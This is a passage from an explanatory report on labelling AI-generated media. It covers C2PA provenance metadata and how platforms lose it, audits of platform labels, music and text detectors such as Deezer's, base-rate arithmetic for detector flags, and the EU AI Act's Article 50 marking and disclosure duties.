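A generator that supports C2PA may not attach the metadata to every copy of its output. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the developers' version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added no C2PA data. When The Decoder tried the consumer version, the download button kept the data, but right-clicking on the video and choosing "Save as" saved a file without it. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported finding the data only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark. A user could therefore unintentionally lose the data before any platform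 was involved.

The camera makers Leica and Nikon began adding C2PA support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Canon also uses the standard. But professional cameras account for a tiny share of what people post. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, matters more because it signs every photo its camera app takes. The app reached the higher assurance level, and Google Photos also supports the standard, according to Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025). Google has since announced C2PA support for video on its last three generations of Pixel phones.

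Apple introduced its own system, Reference Image, in September 2026 as an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains that the sensor signs the raw picture before it leaves the hardware. If the owner wants a version to show others, Apple's servers check that signature, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result. Every such picture has the same Apple signature, so it does not identify the phone or its owner.

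Gregory, who worked on C2PA's own study of possible harms, considers Apple's method of signing photos at the sensor the most reliable capture method so far. But Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud checks catch photographs of a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection. Platforms would have one more signature to support, and because the method applies only to camera pictures, it will not help them identify clip A.

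Public tools for reading the data have spread faster. Gemini can now check Content Credentials, and Google announced in May 2026 that Search and Chrome would do so too. In a demonstration described by Beebom (2026), Gemini identified an image as a Pixel photo that had been edited with generative AI. TikTok's checking tool also reads C2PA data. But when Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 large providers in August 2026, seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

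TikTok has been reading C2PA data since May 2024, according to AI CERTs' *Video Labeling Policies Reshape Social Platforms*, and in July 2026 it announced that it was joining the C2PA steering committee. Other platforms have made similar promises. Posting marked files and checking which ones get a label would test these promises.

### What happened when testers posted marked files

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora and confirmed that the file contained the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". It then posted the video to eight platforms, including TikTok, LinkedIn, X and YouTube, with the default settings. All eight removed the C2PA data, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real. Its notice read "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

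One video can't give a reliable labelling rate. Most of the platforms also hadn't promised to label it, because Meta's and Pinterest's commitments to use the standard covered only images. But TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label AI video, and both failed to label what was in effect clip A, an untouched file from one of the best-known generators.

Indicator ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled what its own tool had made and nothing else. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse, because a company that runs both the generator and the platform doesn't need an industry standard to recognise its own files.

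Some of the missing labels were probably the generators' fault, because Google did not yet add C2PA data consistently. Platforms may also have read the data without displaying a label. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. YouTube now labelled about half of the files and TikTok a third, still behind LinkedIn and Pinterest. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognised every OpenAI file. IPTC inferred from the results that Instagram was checking the IPTC field and ignoring C2PA, and that LinkedIn was doing the reverse. That would explain why LinkedIn missed the Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

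IPTC proposes that every generator write both kinds of metadata. This would take generators very little effort, and it would have fixed many of the March failures without any change by the platforms. But it would also make platforms more dependent on a field that anyone can forge, so it makes more sense as a stopgap than as a reason for Instagram not to read signatures.

In the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 61% of uploads were labelled, which suggests that the improvement continued. By then the deadlines in the EU and California had arrived. Indicator had suggested in 2025 that regulation would achieve what voluntary promises had not.

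These audits all start with files that the testers made and uploaded unaltered. Ordinary users' posts are labelled less often. When the non-profit AI Forensics looked at AI images in search results in 2025, about half of those on TikTok had a label. On Instagram, it found only 13 such posts, and 23% of them had a label. Nobody knows how many of these images had a mark when their makers uploaded them.

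### How the data gets lost

A social network rarely shows the file that a user uploaded. It makes smaller, more compressed copies for different screens and connections, and the software that writes these copies often leaves out the manifest. To keep the provenance record, the platform would have to write and sign a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient and states that the platform resized the video. Copying the old manifest would not work because its hash would not match the new file's bytes.

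That is extra work, but the standard allows for it. A manifest adds only kilobytes to a video of many megabytes, so file size is a poor excuse for not doing it. Some intermediaries already have a way to keep the data. Cloudflare, which delivers images for many websites, can preserve Content Credentials when it resizes a picture if the site's owner turns the option on, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*.

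Re-encoding can't explain the missing labels in the audits either. The platform receives the user's original file before it makes the copies, so it can read the manifest first and store the result with the post. But the copies lose the manifest, so a viewer can't check it herself, and if she downloads the video and posts it on another network, that network can't read it. California's rule against stripping provenance data is aimed at this loss.

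Users can lose this data by cropping a clip, saving it to a laptop first, or taking a screenshot, which is a new file with no link to the original's metadata. Free websites also let people remove a manifest on purpose.

Platforms also have privacy reasons for stripping metadata. They have long deleted it from photos because it can reveal where someone lives, and C2PA data might reveal who made a recording. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but edits with C2PA-enabled software that prompted her for her name, email address and country when she installed it.

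C2PA responds to this worry that its core standard does not support naming individuals, although some groups are developing extensions that do. The filmmaker's safety would therefore depend on which extension her software used and whether she knew about it. A platform could reduce the risk by keeping the statement that AI made the content and removing any personal details, but it would have to sign a new manifest.

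### Finding a lost record again

C2PA lets platforms recover a lost manifest from a stored copy. When the generator makes a video, it hides a watermark containing an identifier in the frames and puts a copy of the manifest in an online repository under the same identifier. If a platform receives the video without its manifest, it can extract the identifier and use it to look up the copy. The repository needs to store only the manifest, which takes far less space than the video.

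If content has no watermark, software can compute a fingerprint, a short description of how a picture looks or a recording sounds, and search the repository for close matches. The fingerprint stays roughly the same after compression. Different pictures may have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review the matches. That is practical for a newspaper checking one image, but not for a platform handling millions of uploads.

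For the accidental version of clip B, the platform would get the full signed record from the repository, whereas a watermark alone might support only a label. This works only if the provider stored the manifest, the watermark survives, and the platform knows which repository to query. C2PA runs no central repository, and its members are still discussing how a lookup should find the right service. The recovered manifest also won't match the altered file's hash, so the platform relies on the watermark to connect the two.

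Watermarks can also fail. In EBU tests, Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Meta's public detector missed some of the company's own images after Reuters cropped them. If someone removes both the watermark and the manifest, the platform can search only by fingerprint, and only if the provider registered one.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Labels can also be wrong when the metadata is accurate. Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts in May 2024, based on the creator's disclosure or signals in the file, including C2PA data and the IPTC field, which Meta still reads (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining IPTC metadata*). Within weeks, photographers were complaining that the label had appeared on real photographs. One was Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, whose picture of a basketball game was about 40 years old. Souza suspected that a change in Adobe's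 cropping tool had triggered the label.

Other photographers found that removing a speck of dust with Photoshop's Generative Fill, which uses an AI model, was enough to get the label. Photoshop had recorded the edit correctly, but Meta turned that record into a label that most readers would take to mean AI had made the whole picture.

Meta at first used the same label, "Made with AI", for images that a model had generated and images that combined real and generated material, although IPTC's vocabulary has a separate term for each. In July 2024 Meta acknowledged that its labels had not always matched people's expectations, citing photos with minor retouching, and replaced "Made with AI" with "AI info", which users could tap for an explanation. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on content that AI had generated.

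This was fairer to photographers, but it made serious manipulation easier to miss. A person who uses Generative Fill to put a weapon in a protester's hand has edited a real photograph, so the notice may now be where few people look. The metadata can record that someone used an AI tool on the picture, but usually not whether the change altered its meaning. To judge that, the platform would have to compare the edited version with the original, which it normally doesn't have.

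Creators were still complaining about wrong labels in August 2026, according to YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026), and some saw an AI badge as a "scarlet letter". By then several platforms were also using detectors that judge the content itself. When a label comes from metadata, a photographer can open the file and find the edit that caused it, but a detector's estimate provides no such record.

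## Detection without a mark: Deezer's music detector and commercial text detectors

If clip B or clip C has no readable mark, a platform has to rely on black-box detection, and someone then has to decide what to do with a video that is probably fake. The French music streaming service Deezer has run its own detector on new uploads since January 2025 and has made similar decisions about music on a large scale.

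### How detectors judge unmarked content

A classifier trained on human-made and AI-made examples uses any difference it finds between them, including differences unrelated to AI. If all the human songs are compressed files from an old archive and all the AI songs are fresh downloads, it may just learn to recognise compression.

Some text detectors need no AI-written examples because they measure how predictable a passage is. The software runs the passage through a language model and records the probability the model gave each word, based on the words before it. It then computes the perplexity,

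perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of word i and T is the number of words. If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. If every word had a probability of one in fifty, it would be 50. Language models favour probable words, so a low value suggests AI. But recipes and legal notices are also predictable. Fast-DetectGPT allows for this by comparing the passage's words with others that the model could have put in the same places. AI text usually scores well above these alternatives, and human text usually doesn't.

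Srinivasan notes that detection tends to be easier for sound and pictures than for text, because sound and pictures can contain flaws too small for people to notice. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains the source of one such flaw. Most music generators first produce a compact version of the sound, then expand it to full resolution in steps called transposed convolutions, each of which adds faint extra energy at regularly spaced frequencies. A step that increases the number of values a second from f to kf leaves ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks, spaced f apart. For example, a step from 5,500 to 44,000 values a second (k = 8) leaves five peaks, at 0, 5.5, 11, 16.5 and 22 kHz. Several steps in a row leave a denser pattern.

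The positions of the peaks depend only on the network's design, and they stayed the same when researchers trained one design on different music collections. Deezer's researchers used this in 2025 to build a small detector. It averages a track's spectrum over time, subtracts the smooth background to leave only the sharp peaks, and applies a simple statistical model to the band between 5 and 16 kHz. In their own tests it was more than 99% accurate. Image generators that enlarge a compact picture in a similar way can leave a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels.

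### What changes when a new generator appears

A new generator can weaken all of these methods. Classifiers have not been trained on its output. A newer language model may choose words that an older scoring model rates as unlikely, which makes its text look more human. A music generator with a different network design has its peaks in different places. Developers can also reduce the peaks on purpose, as MelGAN's developers did when they chose some of the settings for that early audio generator.

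New generators also come out often. *IncrementDET* (2026), a paper on updating music detectors for new generators, lists nine systems released between June 2023 and January 2026, four of them since January 2025. Deezer says it can add almost any generator to its detector "as long as there's access to relevant data examples", and that it has made progress on detecting generators without such examples. Detection may still be weaker for a while after each release. A provider that watermarks its output can avoid this because it can supply the watermark and the tool that reads it on the first day.

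### Deezer's claims and outside tests

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the tool is 99.8% accurate, so it may miss about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks. It may also wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. The tool can also identify which model made a track, because each model leaves its own traces. A video detector that could do this would help with clip B, because the platform would know which provider to ask. Deezer reports successful tests with Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters, but gives no figures.

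Deezer's own customer data offer some indirect support for the low false positive rate. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The detector flagged no tracks for the other 43%. If a typical newcomer brought 500 tracks, a false positive rate of 1% would have produced at least one flag for nearly everybody. Even if every flag was wrong, a rate of about 0.17% would explain the result. This estimate is rough, and songs in playlists may be easier to judge than obscure uploads, but it makes a rate of several per cent unlikely for that kind of music.

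Outsiders can test only Deezer's published research method, which is not its production detector, as *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) points out. Results from these tests vary a lot. For *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) collected about 361,000 tracks, including output from ten generators, and compared eleven detectors. Deezer's method had a balanced accuracy of 97.6%, the average of the share of AI tracks it caught and the share of human tracks it cleared. It also cleared 94.4% of 8,672 human tracks from a separate archive, all uploaded before 2010. Several neural networks scored above 99% on the main test, but the best of them cleared only about 80% of the archive tracks, and most cleared fewer than 60%. They had apparently learned to recognize the human music in their training set better than human music in general.

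Deezer's method may have done well on the old tracks partly because it leans towards calling music human. Liu and colleagues also trained each detector on all but one of the generators and tested it on the one left out. In these tests, Deezer's method missed many tracks from several of the left-out generators, while the strongest neural networks often stayed above 95% balanced accuracy.

Oh tested the method on a smaller set, using a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of the human tracks in a separate calibration sample. It caught 97% of the tracks from one collection of Suno output and 88% from a collection made with Udio, another generator, but only 33% in a mixed group from nine generator sources. It wrongly flagged 2% of human tracks from a music archive and 21% of a set of human recordings from the web that Oh included as hard cases. That set had only 73 tracks before Oh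 split it for testing, so 21% is a poor estimate for human music in general. The best detector in this comparison, ArtifactNet, caught 86.5% of the AI tracks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the human tracks.

For Deezer, the results on Suno and Udio matter more than those on the mixed group, because it names these two generators as the most prolific. A detector can miss music from many generators and still catch most of what people upload, as long as they keep using the few tools it can detect. But a person who wants to avoid the label can choose a generator the detector misses.

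They can also change the song's speed. Speeding up a track by 10% moves the peak at 5.5 kHz to 6.05 kHz and the one at 11 kHz to 12.1 kHz, so the pattern no longer matches the one used for detection. When Liu and colleagues altered the pitch or timing of AI tracks, Deezer's method missed 93.6% of them. Free software can make such changes, and many people make them for innocent reasons, such as fitting a song to a TikTok video.

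Dugelay and colleagues, some of whom work at Deezer, built a detector that can handle changes in playback speed. On a logarithmic frequency scale, a change of speed shifts every peak by the same distance, so the detector slides the expected pattern along the scale until it finds the best match. The position of the match also gives the speed change. They trained the detector on Suno and Udio tracks and tested it at 0.7 to 1.4 times the original speed, where it remained almost perfect. However, it still has to learn the pattern of each new generator design.

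Buyers of commercial music detectors have even more reason to test the vendor's figures. IRCAM, the French music research institute, advertises 99% accuracy and under 1% false positives for its AI Music Detector. Liu and colleagues tested its Ircam Amplify service on 4,500 AI tracks and 1,990 human ones, and it missed 28.9% of the AI tracks. Of the tracks it flagged, 98.6% were AI, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 45 human tracks, or 2.3% of them. In a smaller sample converted to MP3, it missed 63.6% of the AI tracks. A detector from Resemble AI, a company better known for detecting faked speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of the human tracks.

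### What Deezer does after a flag

Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music uploaded there on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The share was roughly 10% in January 2025 (The Next Web, 2026, *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI*). These are Deezer's own counts. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a figure for July 2026 that is lower than Deezer's peak-day share, even though it covers any music made with AI, not just fully generated tracks.

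When the detector flags a track, Deezer labels the album, leaves the track out of editorial playlists and stops its algorithm from recommending it. Listeners can still search for and play the track, but Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes such tracks from search results. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Deezer excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations.

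The flag alone does not stop a track from earning royalties, but Deezer withholds payment for streams it judges fraudulent, such as those from bots, whoever made the music. It found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of all streams, partly because Deezer does not recommend them.

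In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for streaming fraud and any that nobody had played for six months. The fraud rule seems sound, because it requires evidence besides the detector's result. The six-month rule is riskier. If the detector wrongly flags an unknown band's song, Deezer stops recommending it, so people are less likely to play it, and after six months without a play Deezer may delete it.

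At the error rate Deezer claims, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than nine songs on a day with 90,000 human-made uploads. At the 2% that Oh measured for the public method on archive music, it would wrongly flag 1,800. A published independent test of the production tool would show artists which figure is closer to the truth.

### Spotify's reliance on disclosure

Spotify, the largest music streaming service, has left most of the labelling to artists and their distributors, the companies that deliver music to streaming services. According to Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?*, Spotify supports new fields in the metadata standard of DDEX, an industry consortium. An artist could use them to report that AI made the vocals but a person played the instruments, or that AI only helped with post-production. Spotify argues that AI use is a spectrum, so the industry should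 not have to sort every song into "is AI" or "not AI".

Since 11 August 2026, artists on Spotify have also been able to identify themselves as AI-generated, with labels on their profiles from mid-September (Business Standard, *Spotify to ask artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, 2026). The "AI Persona" badge is for artists whose public identity is a photorealistic AI-generated person (Hypebot, *Spotify AI Persona Badge*, 2026), so a real person who uploads songs made entirely with Suno would not seem to need one. Listeners can also flag songs as AI-generated and stop Spotify from recommending them (Carman, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, 2026).

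Spotify is right that the detector can't capture this spectrum. Deezer labels only music that it considers fully AI-generated, but 80% of respondents to the Deezer and Ipsos survey also wanted labels on AI-assisted music. Detection is weaker for such music. When Liu and colleagues had an AI model remix human recordings, Deezer's published method missed 36.8% of the results. The best neural network missed none, but even a perfect detector could not determine whether the artist wrote the melody.

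Disclosure is weak because it depends on people who may be harmed by it. Someone who uploads thousands of generated tracks to collect royalties on bot streams won't fill in the field. Water & Music points out that honest artists also have little reason to disclose AI use, because the label may provoke a backlash. Adoption is also slow, since hundreds of distributors would have to support the new fields. The consortium's earlier standard for voice search took two years to put in place.

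Deezer had only 1.3% of streaming subscribers worldwide in 2023, and Water & Music suggests that its small size makes it easier to take risks. If Spotify made the same mistakes, many more artists would lose much more of their income. But even under Spotify's approach, many distributors run detectors before they send the music on. TuneCore and CD Baby reject fully AI-generated tracks. In Wieduwilt's *Real artist’s song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music*, an independent artist called JKLN says that her distributor, Ditto Music, flagged a song as AI and pulled it from several services, although she had written, produced, recorded and mixed it herself. Spotify still had the track. A label on Deezer would have done an artist in her position less harm than a distributor removing the song everywhere it could.

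### Text and video detectors

Schools, publishers and platforms can buy text detectors from firms such as GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram. These products have a poor reputation, much of it due to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors cleared nearly all the American essays but wrongly flagged the TOEFL essays about 61% of the time on average. The gap probably arises because people writing in a second language tend to use common, predictable words, which gives their text low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

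Newer commercial detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source detector on texts of several genres and lengths, and the commercial detectors as a group outperformed it. Pangram, one of the three, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that had gone through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords AI text to avoid detection. It was the only product that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy.

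The best text detectors are now good enough to be useful, contrary to the common view that text detection doesn't work. But a platform can't assume that the product it buys will perform like the best one in the test. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve detectors on more than six million machine-written texts and found that unfamiliar models, changed generation settings and simple attacks could easily fool them. None of these studies covers the language models that people use in late 2026, so a detector's current performance depends on how well its vendor has kept up with new models. A platform with many second-language writers should also ask for the false positive rate on their writing, because an average over all users could hide a problem like the one Liang and colleagues found.

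The evidence on video matters most for the three test clips, and it is less encouraging. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) is a test set of deepfakes that circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video. Open-source detectors were scored by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation of real from fake and 0.5 for chance. Their AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both detectors and video generators have improved since then. The EU's code of practice describes forensic detection as not yet mature enough, and these results support that description more for video than for text.

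### How much a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong in about half of its flags when few items are AI-made. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 items, and its detector catches 95% of AI items and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 10% of the items are AI-made, the detector correctly flags 95,000 items and wrongly flags 9,000, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-made, it correctly flags 9,500 and wrongly flags 9,900, so about 49% of its flags are right.

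| AI share of items | AI items flagged | Human items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

If a is the AI share, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is ad / (ad + (1 − a)f). As AI items become rarer, the number of correct flags falls with them, but the number of false flags stays almost the same. This is one reason detection suits Deezer, where about half the new tracks on a peak day are AI-made, better than it would suit a network where most people post their own holiday videos. Even within one platform, the same detector might be reliable for accounts that post hundreds of videos a day and nearly useless for family photos.

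A platform can set a stricter threshold, which catches fewer AI items but wrongly flags fewer human ones. Suppose a stricter setting caught only 60% of AI items and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones. On a platform with a million items a day, 1% of them AI, it would flag 6,000 AI items and 990 human ones, so 86% of its flags would be right. This is probably the better setting for labelling, although it would leave 4,000 AI items a day unlabelled. At Deezer's claimed error rates, about 99% of flags would be right even at an AI share of 1%, so the false positive rate matters more here than whether the detector catches 95% or 99% of AI items.

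If 91% of flags are correct, a platform could reasonably use them for labels that people can contest, as long as the wording shows some doubt, as China's "suspected" label does. It would still wrongly label 9,000 human-made items every day. If only 49% are correct, about half the labels would be wrong, and viewers would soon learn to ignore them. Wrong labels may also fall repeatedly on the same people, because a detector that misjudges someone's work once because of their plain English or unusual microphone will probably do so again.

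Removing content should require much stronger evidence than labeling it. Labeling a genuine recording of a politician as AI-generated is harmful, but viewers can still watch the recording and argue about it, which they can't do if the platform deletes it. A detector's flag alone should not be enough to justify removal at any of the error rates in the table. Deezer's rule for fraudulent tracks is a better model because it combines the flag with evidence of what the uploader did.

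Having people review flagged posts makes sense if the platform can afford it. If 1% of posts were AI-generated, reviewers would have 19,400 flagged posts a day. At two minutes each, that is about 650 hours, or 81 people working eight-hour shifts. At 10%, it would take about 430 people. The platform could reduce this by reviewing only posts that are spreading quickly, which would have included the Haifa video. India requires platforms to verify users' declarations, which is likely to create a similar staffing problem, since software can check declarations at scale but can't settle the doubtful ones.

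Reviewers also need evidence besides the content itself. In Deezer and Ipsos's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, so a reviewer who only listens to a flagged track may do little better than the person who complained. An artist can send early drafts or the separate recordings of each instrument, and someone who filmed an event can often supply the original file from the phone, but a writer may have only a version history.

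## The European Union: providers mark, deployers label, platforms are encouraged

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes the companies that generate AI output mainly responsible for identifying it and requires much less of the platforms that show it to people.

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the provider of a system that generates or alters images, audio, video or text has to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. Under Article 50(4), a deployer (someone who uses an AI system other than for private purposes) has to tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, and when text that informs the public about matters of public interest is AI-written.

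Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Output from before August needs no mark. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that the lower limit also applies to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" for marking failures. A start-up with €2 million in turnover would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000, while a company with €100 billion could be fined €3 billion.

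The most detailed interpretation of Article 50 is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow them until a court disagrees. The Commission's own AI Office supervises companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most of the others, and anyone can send a national authority a complaint.

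### Who has a duty and who does not

A provider is any company, wherever it is based, that offers an AI system in the EU under its own name, paid or free. The companies behind the small image apps that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested are therefore providers, even when they rent or download someone else's model. They may rely on a mark that the model's developer adds, but they remain responsible if it is missing or inadequate.

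A deployer decides whether and how to use an AI system. A newspaper whose editors write with AI is a deployer, but its individual journalists are not. A company that lets its advertising agency choose the tools isn't one either. The Commission considers a foreign company covered if it posts a deepfake on the open internet, because the company can expect people in the EU to see it.

Under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, a hosting service or broadcaster that only passes on content made by others is not a deployer, because it has no authority over the use of the AI system that made the content. Facebook, for example, is not a deployer when it shows a video that a user generated elsewhere. The Commission "strongly encouraged" such companies to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but they face no fine under the AI Act if they don't.

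A platform can still have duties under the Act in another role. Meta is the provider of Meta AI, so it has to mark what Meta AI generates, and it is a deployer when it uses AI to make its own advertising. Labeling a user's video does not make Meta a deployer, so it takes on no new duties by doing so.

Under the Commission's reading, the AI Act does not make the platform responsible when someone outside the EU makes a deepfake that Europeans then see, though other laws may. PetaPixel's *EU to Require Labels on Realistic AI Images From Sunday* (2026) told readers that the onus does fall on the platform in that case.

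### The private uploader

The Act's obligations do not apply to people who use AI in "a purely personal, non-professional activity", such as making a family Christmas card with a fake picture on it. The Commission says this exemption also covers people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

Two months earlier, in the Commission's May 2026 draft, the exception did not cover activity that affects public discourse, such as sharing a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise the mayor's decisions, Conventus Law reported. The final version has no such limit and lists social-media deepfakes among the exempt uses. The Commission did not explain the change in the text.

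There are good practical reasons for the wider exemption. Authorities that supervise products are poorly equipped to pursue millions of individual posters, and fines designed for companies would be disproportionate for a private individual. Requiring labels on private political speech would also raise questions about free expression, since people use fake images to mock politicians.

The legal argument is weaker. A video that anyone in the world can watch does not seem "purely personal" in the ordinary sense. EU data protection law has a similar exemption for personal and household activity, and in 2003 the Court of Justice held that it did not cover someone who published information about other people on a website open to everyone. The court could read the AI Act the same way, and private uploaders would then have to label their deepfakes.

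The exemption also doesn't cover activity that brings a person a regular economic benefit, which the guidelines treat as professional. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, makes the same point. A creator who earns advertising income from fake news clips would therefore be a deployer, as would the owner of the Facebook page that posted the Haifa video if they ran it for income. Viewers can't tell whether an account earns money, but the platform often can. The platform is therefore better placed than the authorities to know which uploaders are legally required to label, but the Act doesn't require it to remind them.

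The exclusion for private users also raises a worry about abuse. The think tank interface's *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations* takes up the principle that the exclusion should not cover criminal activity, even if nobody profits, and gives the example of sexual deepfakes used to threaten someone in a private chat. The paragraphs on private users in the final guidelines do not repeat that principle. Since 2 December, a separate ban has applied to AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban probably helps victims more than a labelling rule would, because a label does little to reduce the harm of such an image.

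### Which content needs a mark or a label

The marking duty has exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the material. The Commission's examples include spellchecking, minor colour correction, blurring faces and removing dust spots. Under these exceptions, most of the complaints about Meta's "Made with AI" label would not have arisen. Adding or removing a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning does require a mark. Whether an edit changes the meaning is hard to judge with software, so providers may prefer to mark every edit.

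AI translations of text are also exempt, so any watermark in Claude's translations goes beyond what the law requires. The law also exempts source code, where tests found text watermarks nearly useless.

The deepfake rule is broader than the everyday meaning of the word. The content has to resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic, but the Commission counts things that could plausibly exist, so an invented person or flood can qualify. The maker need not intend to deceive. The rule covers a realistic video of a politician giving a speech but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, so all three test clips are deepfakes. For evidently satirical or artistic works, the deployer can put the notice somewhere less intrusive, such as the credits.

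The disclosure rule for text has a broad exception. A deployer need not disclose AI writing if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines require the reviewer to check the facts, not just the spelling, and any substantive AI change after the editor's approval removes the exemption. Under the code of practice, however, publishers don't have to document the review of each article, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that nobody checked a particular story.

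Article 50(5) requires that people get the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For deepfakes that a deployer publishes, this means telling viewers by the time they first see the content. For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to verify the content opens a detector. A provider can therefore comply with Article 50(2) even if people scroll past a marked video without learning that it is AI-generated.

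### Two layers of marking

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* specifies techniques. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it, and it was published on 10 June 2026 after three rounds of consultation. Signing it is voluntary.

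A solution is effective if people can get a detection result and understand it, and reliable if it gives accurate results on unaltered content. It is robust if it still works after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if it works across different companies' systems.

The experts concluded that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for images, audio, video and documents. For these formats, signatories therefore have to use both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata that records whether the content is AI-made. A signatory that can prove that one technique works as well as the two together may use it alone.

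Under the code, free-form text, such as the words in a chat window or on a web page, needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document needs both a watermark and metadata, but the metadata is lost when someone copies the text out of the file.

Text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, needs no watermark. The experts wrote that current techniques offer "at least a basic level of reliability" from 200 tokens upwards, and they expect the threshold to fall. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the public SynthID code, the detector missed most watermarked prose of that length, which suggests that reliability there may be low. Most comments and many posts on social networks are shorter than 200 tokens, so a person can use a compliant provider to fill a comment section with short AI-written replies that carry no watermark.

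Providers that sign the code may also log their output or store fingerprints of it, which would help identify content that has lost its marks. These records are optional and can't replace the two layers. The experts were concerned about privacy and cost. A signatory that keeps logs must record only its output, not users' prompts, and let users control what it stores and for how long.

Signatories must also keep the metadata in files that users upload for editing, as far as this is feasible, and their terms must forbid users to remove it. They may not offer or promote tools for removing marks. This ban does not apply to the developers who released removal tools for Claude's watermark, unless they have signed the code.

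### Detectors for the public and for experts

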